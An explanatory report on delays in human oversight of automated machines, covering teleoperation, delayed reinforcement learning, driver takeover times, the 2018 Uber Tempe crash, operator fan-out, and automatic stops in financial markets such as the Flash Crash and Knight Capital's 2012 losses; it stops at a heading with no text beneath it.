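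Touch can also replace some of the missing information. In an experiment in *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023), people used a robot to move a cube while the picture was delayed, but a simulation let them feel contact immediately. They placed the cube about as accurately as people who worked without a delay, though they took longer. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the accuracy was equal. The simulated touch depends on the same kind of model as the line figure, so it would mislead the operator if the real cube weren't where the model placed it.

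### Actions already under way

A program that steers through a delay has to predict too. Suppose each of its commands takes d steps to reach the machine. Whenever the program chooses a command, the d previous ones are still on their way and will change the situation before the new one arrives. To choose well, the program needs both the last observed situation and the list of commands still on their way. Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022) explain in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* that the problem is the same if the commands arrive immediately but the observations are d steps old.

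With A possible actions, the number of different lists is

Aᵈ

With 5 possible actions and a delay of 6 steps, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible action sequences for every observed situation, and each further step of delay multiplies that number by five. A learning program that treated every combination of situation and sequence separately would need a very large amount of experience.

Firoiu and colleagues tested this difficulty in 2018 by giving game-playing agents human reaction times. According to Liotet's *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they argued that agents without a delay have an unfair advantage, because many games show 60 images a second while some groups of people need about 250 milliseconds to react. That delay lasts 15 steps, so an agent with 5 possible actions at each step could have any of more than 30 billion lists of actions under way. The agents performed much worse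 under the delay. To compensate, Firoiu and colleagues used a neural network that predicts the present situation from the last observed one and the actions under way, much as a predictive display does for a person.

Liotet later proved that a longer constant delay lowers the best total reward an agent can achieve. Prediction can recover only part of the loss unless the agent's surroundings are perfectly predictable.

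Liotet and colleagues instead trained a delayed agent to imitate an expert program that sees the present situation. The agent gets an old observation and the list of actions taken since then, and learns which action the expert chose. The method worked well in simulated walking, classic control problems and trading. It requires an expert without a delay, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not on a real machine. Imitation can also go wrong when the present situation is uncertain. If a robot may be slightly to the left or right of a tree, the expert would steer left in one case and right in the other. A delayed agent that learned the average of the two actions would drive into the tree.

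These methods assume a constant delay. On a real network the delay varies, and the agent can't tell in advance when a command will arrive. Many systems handle this by holding every command until the longest possible delay has passed, so even commands that arrive quickly are carried out late. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, avoid this by having the agent send a table of actions. The first row is for a message that arrives after one step, the second for one that arrives after two, and so on. Each row also contains further actions in case the next message is late or gets lost. A small program next to the machine checks how late the message is and picks the matching row.

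This method did better than the others on all but one of the simulated walking and running tasks, and was about level with the best on that one. Some of the tasks used delays recorded on a real wireless network. A person could use the same idea by sending conditional instructions, such as "if the gripper is still open when this arrives, stop". But Wikman and colleagues' agent writes a new table at every step, which no person could do.

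Common tests of agents can hide the effect of delay, for example by pausing the game while the agent decides. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the shooting game Doom in real time. They had trained a small program to imitate a scripted player, and it shot less accurately than the script. To find out why, they added a player that made the script's decisions but waited about as long as the program before each one. On one computer, waiting lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and the program's worse decisions lowered it by about as much again. On a second computer, which almost never skipped a step of the game, the loss from waiting disappeared but the loss from worse decisions remained.

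The program usually decided in 2 milliseconds, and each step of the game lasted 29, so the loss on the first computer probably came from occasional stalls. An average would hide these stalls, just as it hides the slowest human responses. Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt with a deadline of 400 milliseconds for each decision. Once decisions came later than that, their quality no longer mattered. Tests of human overseers could miss this effect if people review an agent's actions in a paused recording, because such tests measure how well people judge the actions but not whether they would have responded in time.

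### A fast control loop at the machine

With both prediction and waiting, the person still controls every movement. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which the machine runs its own fast control loop while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. They developed it to work around transmission delay, but it also helps when there is no such delay, because a gripper that detects a glass slipping can tighten its hold sooner than any person could command it to.

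The stability limit shows why this works. If sensors and a computer at the machine complete the loop in 10 milliseconds, the same simple kind of correction can control errors that double in as little as about 7 milliseconds. The operator's signal still takes seconds, but it now carries a goal, such as "put the block there", and a late goal doesn't make the arm oscillate. The operator also waits less often. If the 12 waits in the earlier example fell to 2, then with a 3.5-second delay the job would take about 12 seconds instead of 49.

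An early system built for NASA let operators choose among three levels of automation for a robot arm. At the lowest, they controlled the arm manually. At the highest, they wrote sequences of movements in a programming language simple enough for beginners, and a computer at the arm carried them out. Supervisory control, in which the computer executes the operator's instructions, had an advantage over manual control with or without a 3-second delay. Engineers have since sent robots whole tasks instead of individual movements, which let them control the robots through delays more than 40 times as long as the robots' own response times.

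Many machines that seem directly controlled already work partly this way. The operator in *ExtremControl* supplies target positions for the robot's hands, feet, torso and pelvis, and a control program turns them into joint movements and manages the robot's balance. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the operator returned few balls, but she didn't also have to balance the robot through that delay.

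The local loop can correct only what it senses. A gripper without a force sensor would have jammed against Black's table under supervisory control too, and a computer that kept repeating the command might have damaged it. A system from 1993 therefore had the robot send back data whenever a step failed, so that the operator could feel how the arm had moved and decide what to do next. This works only if the robot detects the failure. If it carries out a wrong goal smoothly, the local loop detects no error, and the operator has to notice the mistake herself, though she may have lost track of the details by then.

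The oversight delay determines which hazards the machine has to handle alone. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966), people drove a vehicle at up to 5 miles an hour with commands that took effect 2.6 seconds late. If the driver also needs a second to notice an obstacle and decide to stop, the vehicle at that speed travels 8 metres before it begins to brake. Its own sensors have to detect any obstacle that appears closer than that, because the driver cannot stop the vehicle in time, however carefully she is watching.

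## Taking over from automation and watching several machines

An operator who steers a machine over a delayed connection knows what she last told it to do, but under supervisory control, which engineers first proposed for distant robots, she may know only the goal she set. If the machine fails and she has to take over, she must first find out where it is, what it was doing and what is about to happen.

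### What people lose by watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can enlarge the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operators to deal with whatever goes wrong. The operators then get little practice at the controls, but have to use them when the plant is behaving abnormally. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

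Automation can also make a fault harder to notice. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, so the operator may not notice the leak until it is nearly too late. When a computer makes decisions faster than people can, and from more data, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. According to Bainbridge, the operator can then judge only whether the results look acceptable.

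*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology. It concludes that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Case studies can show that a problem persists, but not how common it is.

The operator lacks what is usually called situation awareness. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), the engineer Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone may perceive brake lights ahead almost at once. She takes longer to understand that the whole lane has stopped, and longer still to foresee that she can't stop in time and has to change lanes.

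Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with advice from an expert system, which then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from making decisions to following them. If so, the loss differs from the decline in vigilance during long watches and could affect even someone who paid attention throughout.

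### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeovers come from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 people. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the hazard itself if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, about twelve times as long as people need to press a mouse button when a bull's eye appears.

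Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| A warning instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
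| Warning by sound instead of sight alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Handheld devices slow drivers more than other visual tasks do, probably because the driver has to put the device down. Moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the warning.

Drivers' age made no clear difference to takeover times, although older people have slower simple reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these times largely reflect how urgent drivers think the situation is. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment in which drivers got a 60-second countdown and had no reason to rush.

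The overall mean takeover time is probably too low for ordinary driving. Many participants took over several times within an hour, whereas a driver with a reliable car might go months between takeovers. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator either watched the automated car drive or read a newspaper until a voice asked them to resume control. Digital Trends reported that the simulated car was travelling at 70 miles an hour and that people who had only been watching took a median of 4.56 seconds. Their times ranged from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds, and the car would have covered about 800 metres in the longest. The newspaper readers were slower and varied more. Because there was no emergency, these times don't show how fast people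 could have reacted, but the spread makes it hard to choose when the car should give its warning. The researchers wanted designers to consider the whole range and not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

More recent work supports that advice. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment they list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If those times were log-normal, about 5% of the drivers would need more than 7 seconds, a common warning time in this research. For the older group, which averaged 4.33 seconds, the figure would be about 8%. Some of these drivers would have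 hurried if they had known they had only 7 seconds.

### Touching the controls and driving well

Researchers generally measure takeover time until the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without knowing what is on the road ahead.

Drivers take the controls sooner when they have less warning. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which drivers took over after an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds to act, and after 3.04 seconds when they had 7. That left them about 1.9 seconds to deal with the hazard in the first case and about 4 in the second. In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

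Experientia's *taking back control of an autonomous car takes five to eight seconds* describes a Stanford experiment that measured whether drivers got past a hazard after the automation switched off. It switched off 2, 5 or 8 seconds before 27 drivers in a simulator reached the hazard. Few of those with 2 seconds got through safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 seconds did. None of the drivers had been doing anything else while the car drove, so phones or newspapers can't explain the poor results with 2 seconds.

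Liang and colleagues therefore divide the warning time into two parts:

warning time = takeover time + buffer

A warning needs to allow time for the takeover itself, plus a buffer for understanding the situation and manoeuvring. Across ten studies that recommended warning times, the takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the buffer was 6 seconds. The buffer figure is less solid because in eight of the studies, researchers recommended the longest time they had tested or an even longer one, so the average depends partly on which times they happened to try. Another experiment compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

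Increasing the warning time stops helping at some point, because drivers who see no danger yet may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance*, a 2025 study, mentions considerable debate about the best warning time and uses the customary 7 seconds.

At 120 kilometres an hour, a 7-second warning requires the car to recognise an obstacle 233 metres ahead. de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, doubt that sensors can do this reliably. They argue that a car able to do it should also be able to brake or steer by itself, and they see no good reason to hand a potentially lethal situation to a person who is reading. This seems right for obstacles, since the machine reacts faster than the driver. It applies less to roadworks or motorway exits, which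 may be on the car's map. In those cases, though, the car could give 20 seconds' notice or more, and the driver's reaction time would hardly matter.

### Faults without a warning

Few of these experiments left drivers to discover the problem by themselves. De Winter and colleagues point out that 93% of the takeover times in the 2019 meta-analysis followed a warning. In about three-quarters of almost 160,000 recorded cases where real test cars stopped driving themselves, however, the human driver had intervened before the car gave any warning.

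The little evidence on unwarned takeovers probably makes them look too easy. In the meta-analysis, a warning saved drivers only 0.58 seconds on average, but that figure leaves out drivers who missed the hazard altogether, whom a warning would have helped most. Data from real roads also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. Ordinary owners would probably be slower, because test drivers are trained and supposed to be alert.

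Some warnings come too late to help the driver. The 2025 paper *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes in situations their software couldn't handle. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Even a driver who reacted as fast as people press a button in the laboratory would have had about a quarter to a third of a second left to grip the wheel and turn it.

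### The crash in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. An operator sat behind the wheel with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls and intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events:

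| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, 74 metres from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software reclassifies the woman as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software registers an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
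| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alarm | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated driving switches off | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The software's longest delay was the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and predicting a collision. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. The designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

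The software then waited one second, because Uber had programmed a pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Uber expected the operator to take over if the danger was real, but no sound told her that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking within the limit Uber had set for the software could no longer do so, and the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

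Faster reactions would hardly have helped the operator, because most of her delay was the five seconds she spent looking down. Once she looked up, she turned the wheel within about a second, which is fast compared with the takeover times above.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The lower estimate is measured from when the car left the curve, since drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. In the experiments Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers in urgent situations took 2.25 seconds on average, so a typical driver might have narrowly missed the 2-second limit.

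The estimate appears cautious, however. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact than one that keeps its speed. With the braking force the police measured, the car could stop from 44 miles an hour in about 21 metres, which it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. By this calculation, which ignores the moment brakes take to build up force, the operator could have started braking as late as 1.1 seconds before the impact. She looked up at about that time, so she had no time left to react.

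An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first predicted the collision, would also have come too late for nearly any human response, but automatic braking could still have helped. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their system was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed perfect sensors, but separate track tests in Britain also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed down greatly.

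About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signaled that it was switching itself off, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. She had no such prompt before the crash and had to notice the danger herself, on a route she had already completed 73 times with the car driving. She had looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving, so if a hazard had appeared at a random moment, there was about a one-in-three chance that she would have been looking away. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

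The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators among the contributing causes. Uber recorded its operators on camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and five months before the crash the company had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If that is true, the arrangement was weak with any operator, because even one who stayed off her phone might eventually have missed a fault.

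After the crash, Uber made changes that addressed separate parts of the delay. It brought back the second crew member and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, phased out the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### How many machines one person can supervise

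The Tempe operator had one car to watch, but someone who supervises several machines has to look away from most of them, even if she does her job perfectly. The number of machines or software agents that one person can supervise at once is called the fan-out.

A simple estimate of it uses two times. Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it right. While one machine runs by itself, she can attend to others, and the number she has time for is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Including the first machine gives

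fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot runs for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. Each robot uses 20 seconds of the operator's time in every 80, so four keep her fully occupied.

Now suppose that each robot waits another 20 seconds for help, because the operator first has to work out what it has been doing. Adding this to the interaction time gives

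60 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5

The operator can look after two robots properly, but not three. The robots are as capable as before, and she corrects them just as fast. The difference comes entirely from the time she spends rebuilding her situation awareness whenever she switches robots.

The formula's result depends on what performance counts as acceptable. A manager who tolerates more errors can leave each robot alone for longer and report a higher fan-out without improving anything. Neglect time also falls in difficult surroundings, so a fan-out measured in an empty warehouse is a poor estimate for a busy one.

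Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), found experimental support for a version of the formula, but they calculated the operator's effort per robot from the formula instead of timing it separately, which makes the agreement less convincing. To measure how long a robot could go without attention, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), gave operators a second task. They used the results to predict how well teams of robots would perform, assuming the robots worked independently of one another.

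*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) examined how waiting limits the number of simulated drones one operator can control. Drones waited while the operator reorientated herself, while she was busy with other drones, and while she didn't realise that they needed her. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting was of the third kind, caused by lost situation awareness. It reduced her capacity by 36% even when the drones were so automated that she dealt only with exceptions.

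### Queues for attention

The most serious objection to the formula is that it assumes predictable demands. Four robots fit exactly into the operator's time only if each one needs help just as she finishes with another. Real robots sometimes need help at the same time and sometimes leave her with nothing to do.

A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. It keeps the averages of 60 and 20 seconds but lets both times vary randomly, with exponential distributions. The operator helps the robots in the order they call and needs no extra time to reorient herself.

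| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for attention | Time each robot runs acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 s | 75% |
| 2 | 47% | 5 s | 71% |
| 3 | 65% | 12 s | 65% |
| 4 | 79% | 21 s | 60% |
| 6 | 95% | 47 s | 47% |

With four robots, the average wait is about as long as the 20 seconds in the example above, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. About half the calls wait longer than 10 seconds, and about one in ten waits longer than a minute. A company that judged her workload by how busy she looked might give her two more robots, which would more than double the average wait.

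Adding such waits to the interaction time, as in the 2.5 example, isn't a strictly correct measure of the operator's capacity, because she works on another robot while one waits. If the waiting is acceptable, she can run six robots and get more total work out of them than out of four. That may be sensible for goods in a warehouse, but not when a waiting robot can do harm, because the full wait then counts towards the oversight delay.

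Faults with a common cause produce the worst queues. If a faulty map stops all four robots at once, the last one waits 60 seconds on average for the operator to finish with the other three. The averages in the table don't cover this case, since the model treats the robots as independent.

The model also assumes that robots signal when they need help. If they don't, the operator has to inspect them in turn. If she spends 10 seconds on each of four robots, each one goes unwatched for 30 seconds out of every 40, and each additional robot lengthens that gap by 10 seconds. Handling urgent cases first would shorten the wait for robots that can detect an emergency, but a robot with an undetected fault would still have to wait its turn.

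## Automatic stops in financial markets

Nobody can watch all the programs that trade on a stock exchange, many of which act within milliseconds. Exchanges and regulators therefore rely partly on automatic stops, which halt activity when a preset condition is met, without waiting for a human decision. Because markets record nearly everything that happens in them, they are the best-documented case of software acting faster than its supervisors can react.

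### Price jumps that end before anyone reacts

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond, for sudden jumps. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times before rising, losing more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. They defined a spike by the same rule in reverse. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or at least a dozen per trading day. One crash took 25 milliseconds, about a ninth of the average simple reaction time.

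The sizes of the jumps that lasted more than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in slower price movements, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They argue that people no longer take part below these durations, and machines alone set the price.

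Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders choose among 2^(m+1) simple strategies, where m is the number of recent price movements that a strategy takes into account. Very fast programs have time for only a small m. If there are far more traders than strategies, many traders use the same one and buy or sell together. The typical size σ of a price movement is then at least

σ = (N/√3) × 2^(−(m+1)/2) × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1)))

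and if there are more strategies than traders, it is about

σ = √N × √(1 − N/2^(m+1))

With 1,000 traders, m = 3 gives 16 strategies and a typical movement of at least 144 units, while m = 12 gives 8,192 strategies and a typical movement of about 30 units. Most orders cancel out when traders act independently.

The match with human reaction times is weaker evidence than it looks. Human response times range from a quarter of a second to several seconds, depending on the task, so almost any threshold in this range is close to one of them. One person's very large order can also use up the waiting offers in milliseconds, so a short crash doesn't prove that a machine started it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) compares such jumps in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021 and mentions the behaviour of human traders as a possible cause. Johnson and colleagues also allowed for other explanations and wrote that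 testing them might require data on who made each trade.

Whatever starts these jumps, they end before anyone can intervene. The 2013 version of the study, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, focuses on this loss of real-time intervention. But the most costly failures on record lasted for minutes, long enough for people to notice them.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of the crash by the SEC, which regulates US share markets, and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

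| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them, and the price falls 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 offers to buy remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day, and an automatic stop pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
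| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Over the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day, so the program would sell nearly eight times as fast if it kept to its target, even if much of the volume came from fast traders passing contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms tended to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, ahead of slower traders.

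The first 13 minutes gave a person plenty of time to react, but it was much harder to recognise that a large but ordinary sale was turning into a crash. The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work that out, but it could stop sellers from taking the few remaining offers to buy while new ones arrived. Prices steadied straight afterwards, although a single case can't prove that the pause was the reason. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction that collects orders and restarts trading at one price.

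The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. This form of rollback is possible only because the exchanges keep a shared record and have rules for obvious errors.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

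On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a mistake in a software update, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes. Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. In the days before August 1, a technician put new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on.

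The old function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test the function again. When the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

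Reaction time was a tiny part of this delay. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the technology team spent the time looking for the cause while the router kept trading. If someone had shut off the router after 2.7 seconds, the average time drivers need to take over a car, it would have made about 4,000 trades at its average rate instead of 4 million. The SEC does not divide the 45 minutes into stages, but even a full minute to notice the problem and press a button would leave 44 minutes spent on other things.

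The staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted trades came from, because the trades appeared in an account that also held positions from other sources. The monitoring program gave no alarms and didn't display the limits for each account, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy.

The team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which reactivated the old function on those servers too. Restoring the previous version is a common response to a failed update, but here that version contained the fault. A rollback can therefore spread an error if the team hasn't correctly diagnosed the cause.

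Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without first diagnosing the fault, but the firm had no procedure for when to do so, which the SEC criticised. Staff may have hesitated because disconnecting it would have been costly, since the router normally handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

Knight also missed an earlier chance to prevent all the harm. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error involving the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The first email came 89 minutes before the market opened, so staff had about twice as long to respond as the failure itself lasted.

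A machine could have stopped the trading much sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies in another part of the firm. When the SEC announced the settlement, it put Knight's penalty at $12 million and said the case was its first under the market access rule, which requires automatic checks on orders.

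### Safeguards from the order to the whole market

The market access rule applies earliest, before an order leaves the firm. Brokers must have controls that block an order if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is unreasonable, or if it appears to be a duplicate. Each firm sets its own limits, and a poor choice can make a check useless. Knight's router rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but most of its unwanted orders were at normal prices, and the check didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that leave a router with those that enter it, which would have exposed the problem when Knight's router turned 212 orders into millions.

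Exchanges' computers enforce price bands, which limit the prices at which a share can trade. The US bands were introduced in two phases in 2013, and SEC economists describe them as more finely calibrated than the single-share halts they replaced. For most of the day, shares in large companies can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange's computers pause trading in that share for five minutes. During the pause, people and programs can enter or cancel orders for the auction that reopens trading.

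Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each pause trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A machine also triggers these halts, but the 15-minute pauses give people time to read the news, check their positions, withdraw orders and decide whether to buy at the lower prices.

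EU rules on algorithmic trading also require investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. No numerical threshold triggers the cancellation, and a person usually decides. The cancel function therefore still depends on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to act before understanding it.

| Safeguard | Usual trigger | Who or what triggers it | Effect |
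|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sending | The firm's own limits | Machine | Blocks the order |
| Price band | 5% from the recent average for large companies | Machine | Blocks trades outside the band, then pauses the share for 5 minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | Machine | Pauses the market for 15 minutes or closes it for the day |
| Cancelling all orders | No fixed threshold | Usually a person | Withdraws unexecuted orders |

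Cancelling all orders would not have been enough at Knight. Most of the harm came from orders that exchanges had already executed, and the router, if left running, would soon have replaced the cancelled orders with new ones. The firm also needed to block new orders and then decide what to do with the shares it had bought.

Market-wide safeguards can also miss a fault that ruins one firm. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight made more than a fifth of all trades and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Its influence was smaller in the other 79, so price bands would have given little protection there.

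### A thousand halts in one morning

The US safeguards failed in several ways on August 24, 2015. According to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% down, fell to 7.8% below its previous close by 9:35 and was back at its opening price by 9:40. The market-wide circuit breaker, set at 7%, did not trigger.

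The likely reason is that the index was out of date. The New York Stock Exchange opens its shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. If companies worth half the index haven't opened and the others have fallen 8%, the index shows a fall of only 4%. The published index stayed well above the true level until about 9:42, so the automatic stop also had a detection delay. It is uncertain whether a halt would have helped, because a 15-minute pause that began at 9:35 would have stopped trading until 9:50, well after this fund had recovered.

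Price bands, by contrast, halted trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. That is an average of more than three halts each, although 80% of all such products had none. The funds were hard to value because many of the shares they held had not yet started trading.

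The late opening can't fully explain the disorder, since the price of a large fund that follows Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though those shares opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the halts to a surge in trading and a shortage of people and firms willing to take the other side. The halts may therefore have been more a symptom of the disorder than its cause. Still, the number of halts shows that a single pause often didn't restore normal trading.

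InvestmentNews also describes what happened to two advisers that morning. Theodore Feight had set stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price has fallen by a chosen amount. Orders meant to limit losses to 15% led to losses of 30% because the price had fallen much further by the time they sold. Paul Schatz saw the low prices and tried to buy, but prices rebounded before he could finish typing his orders.

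### Racing to sell before the halt

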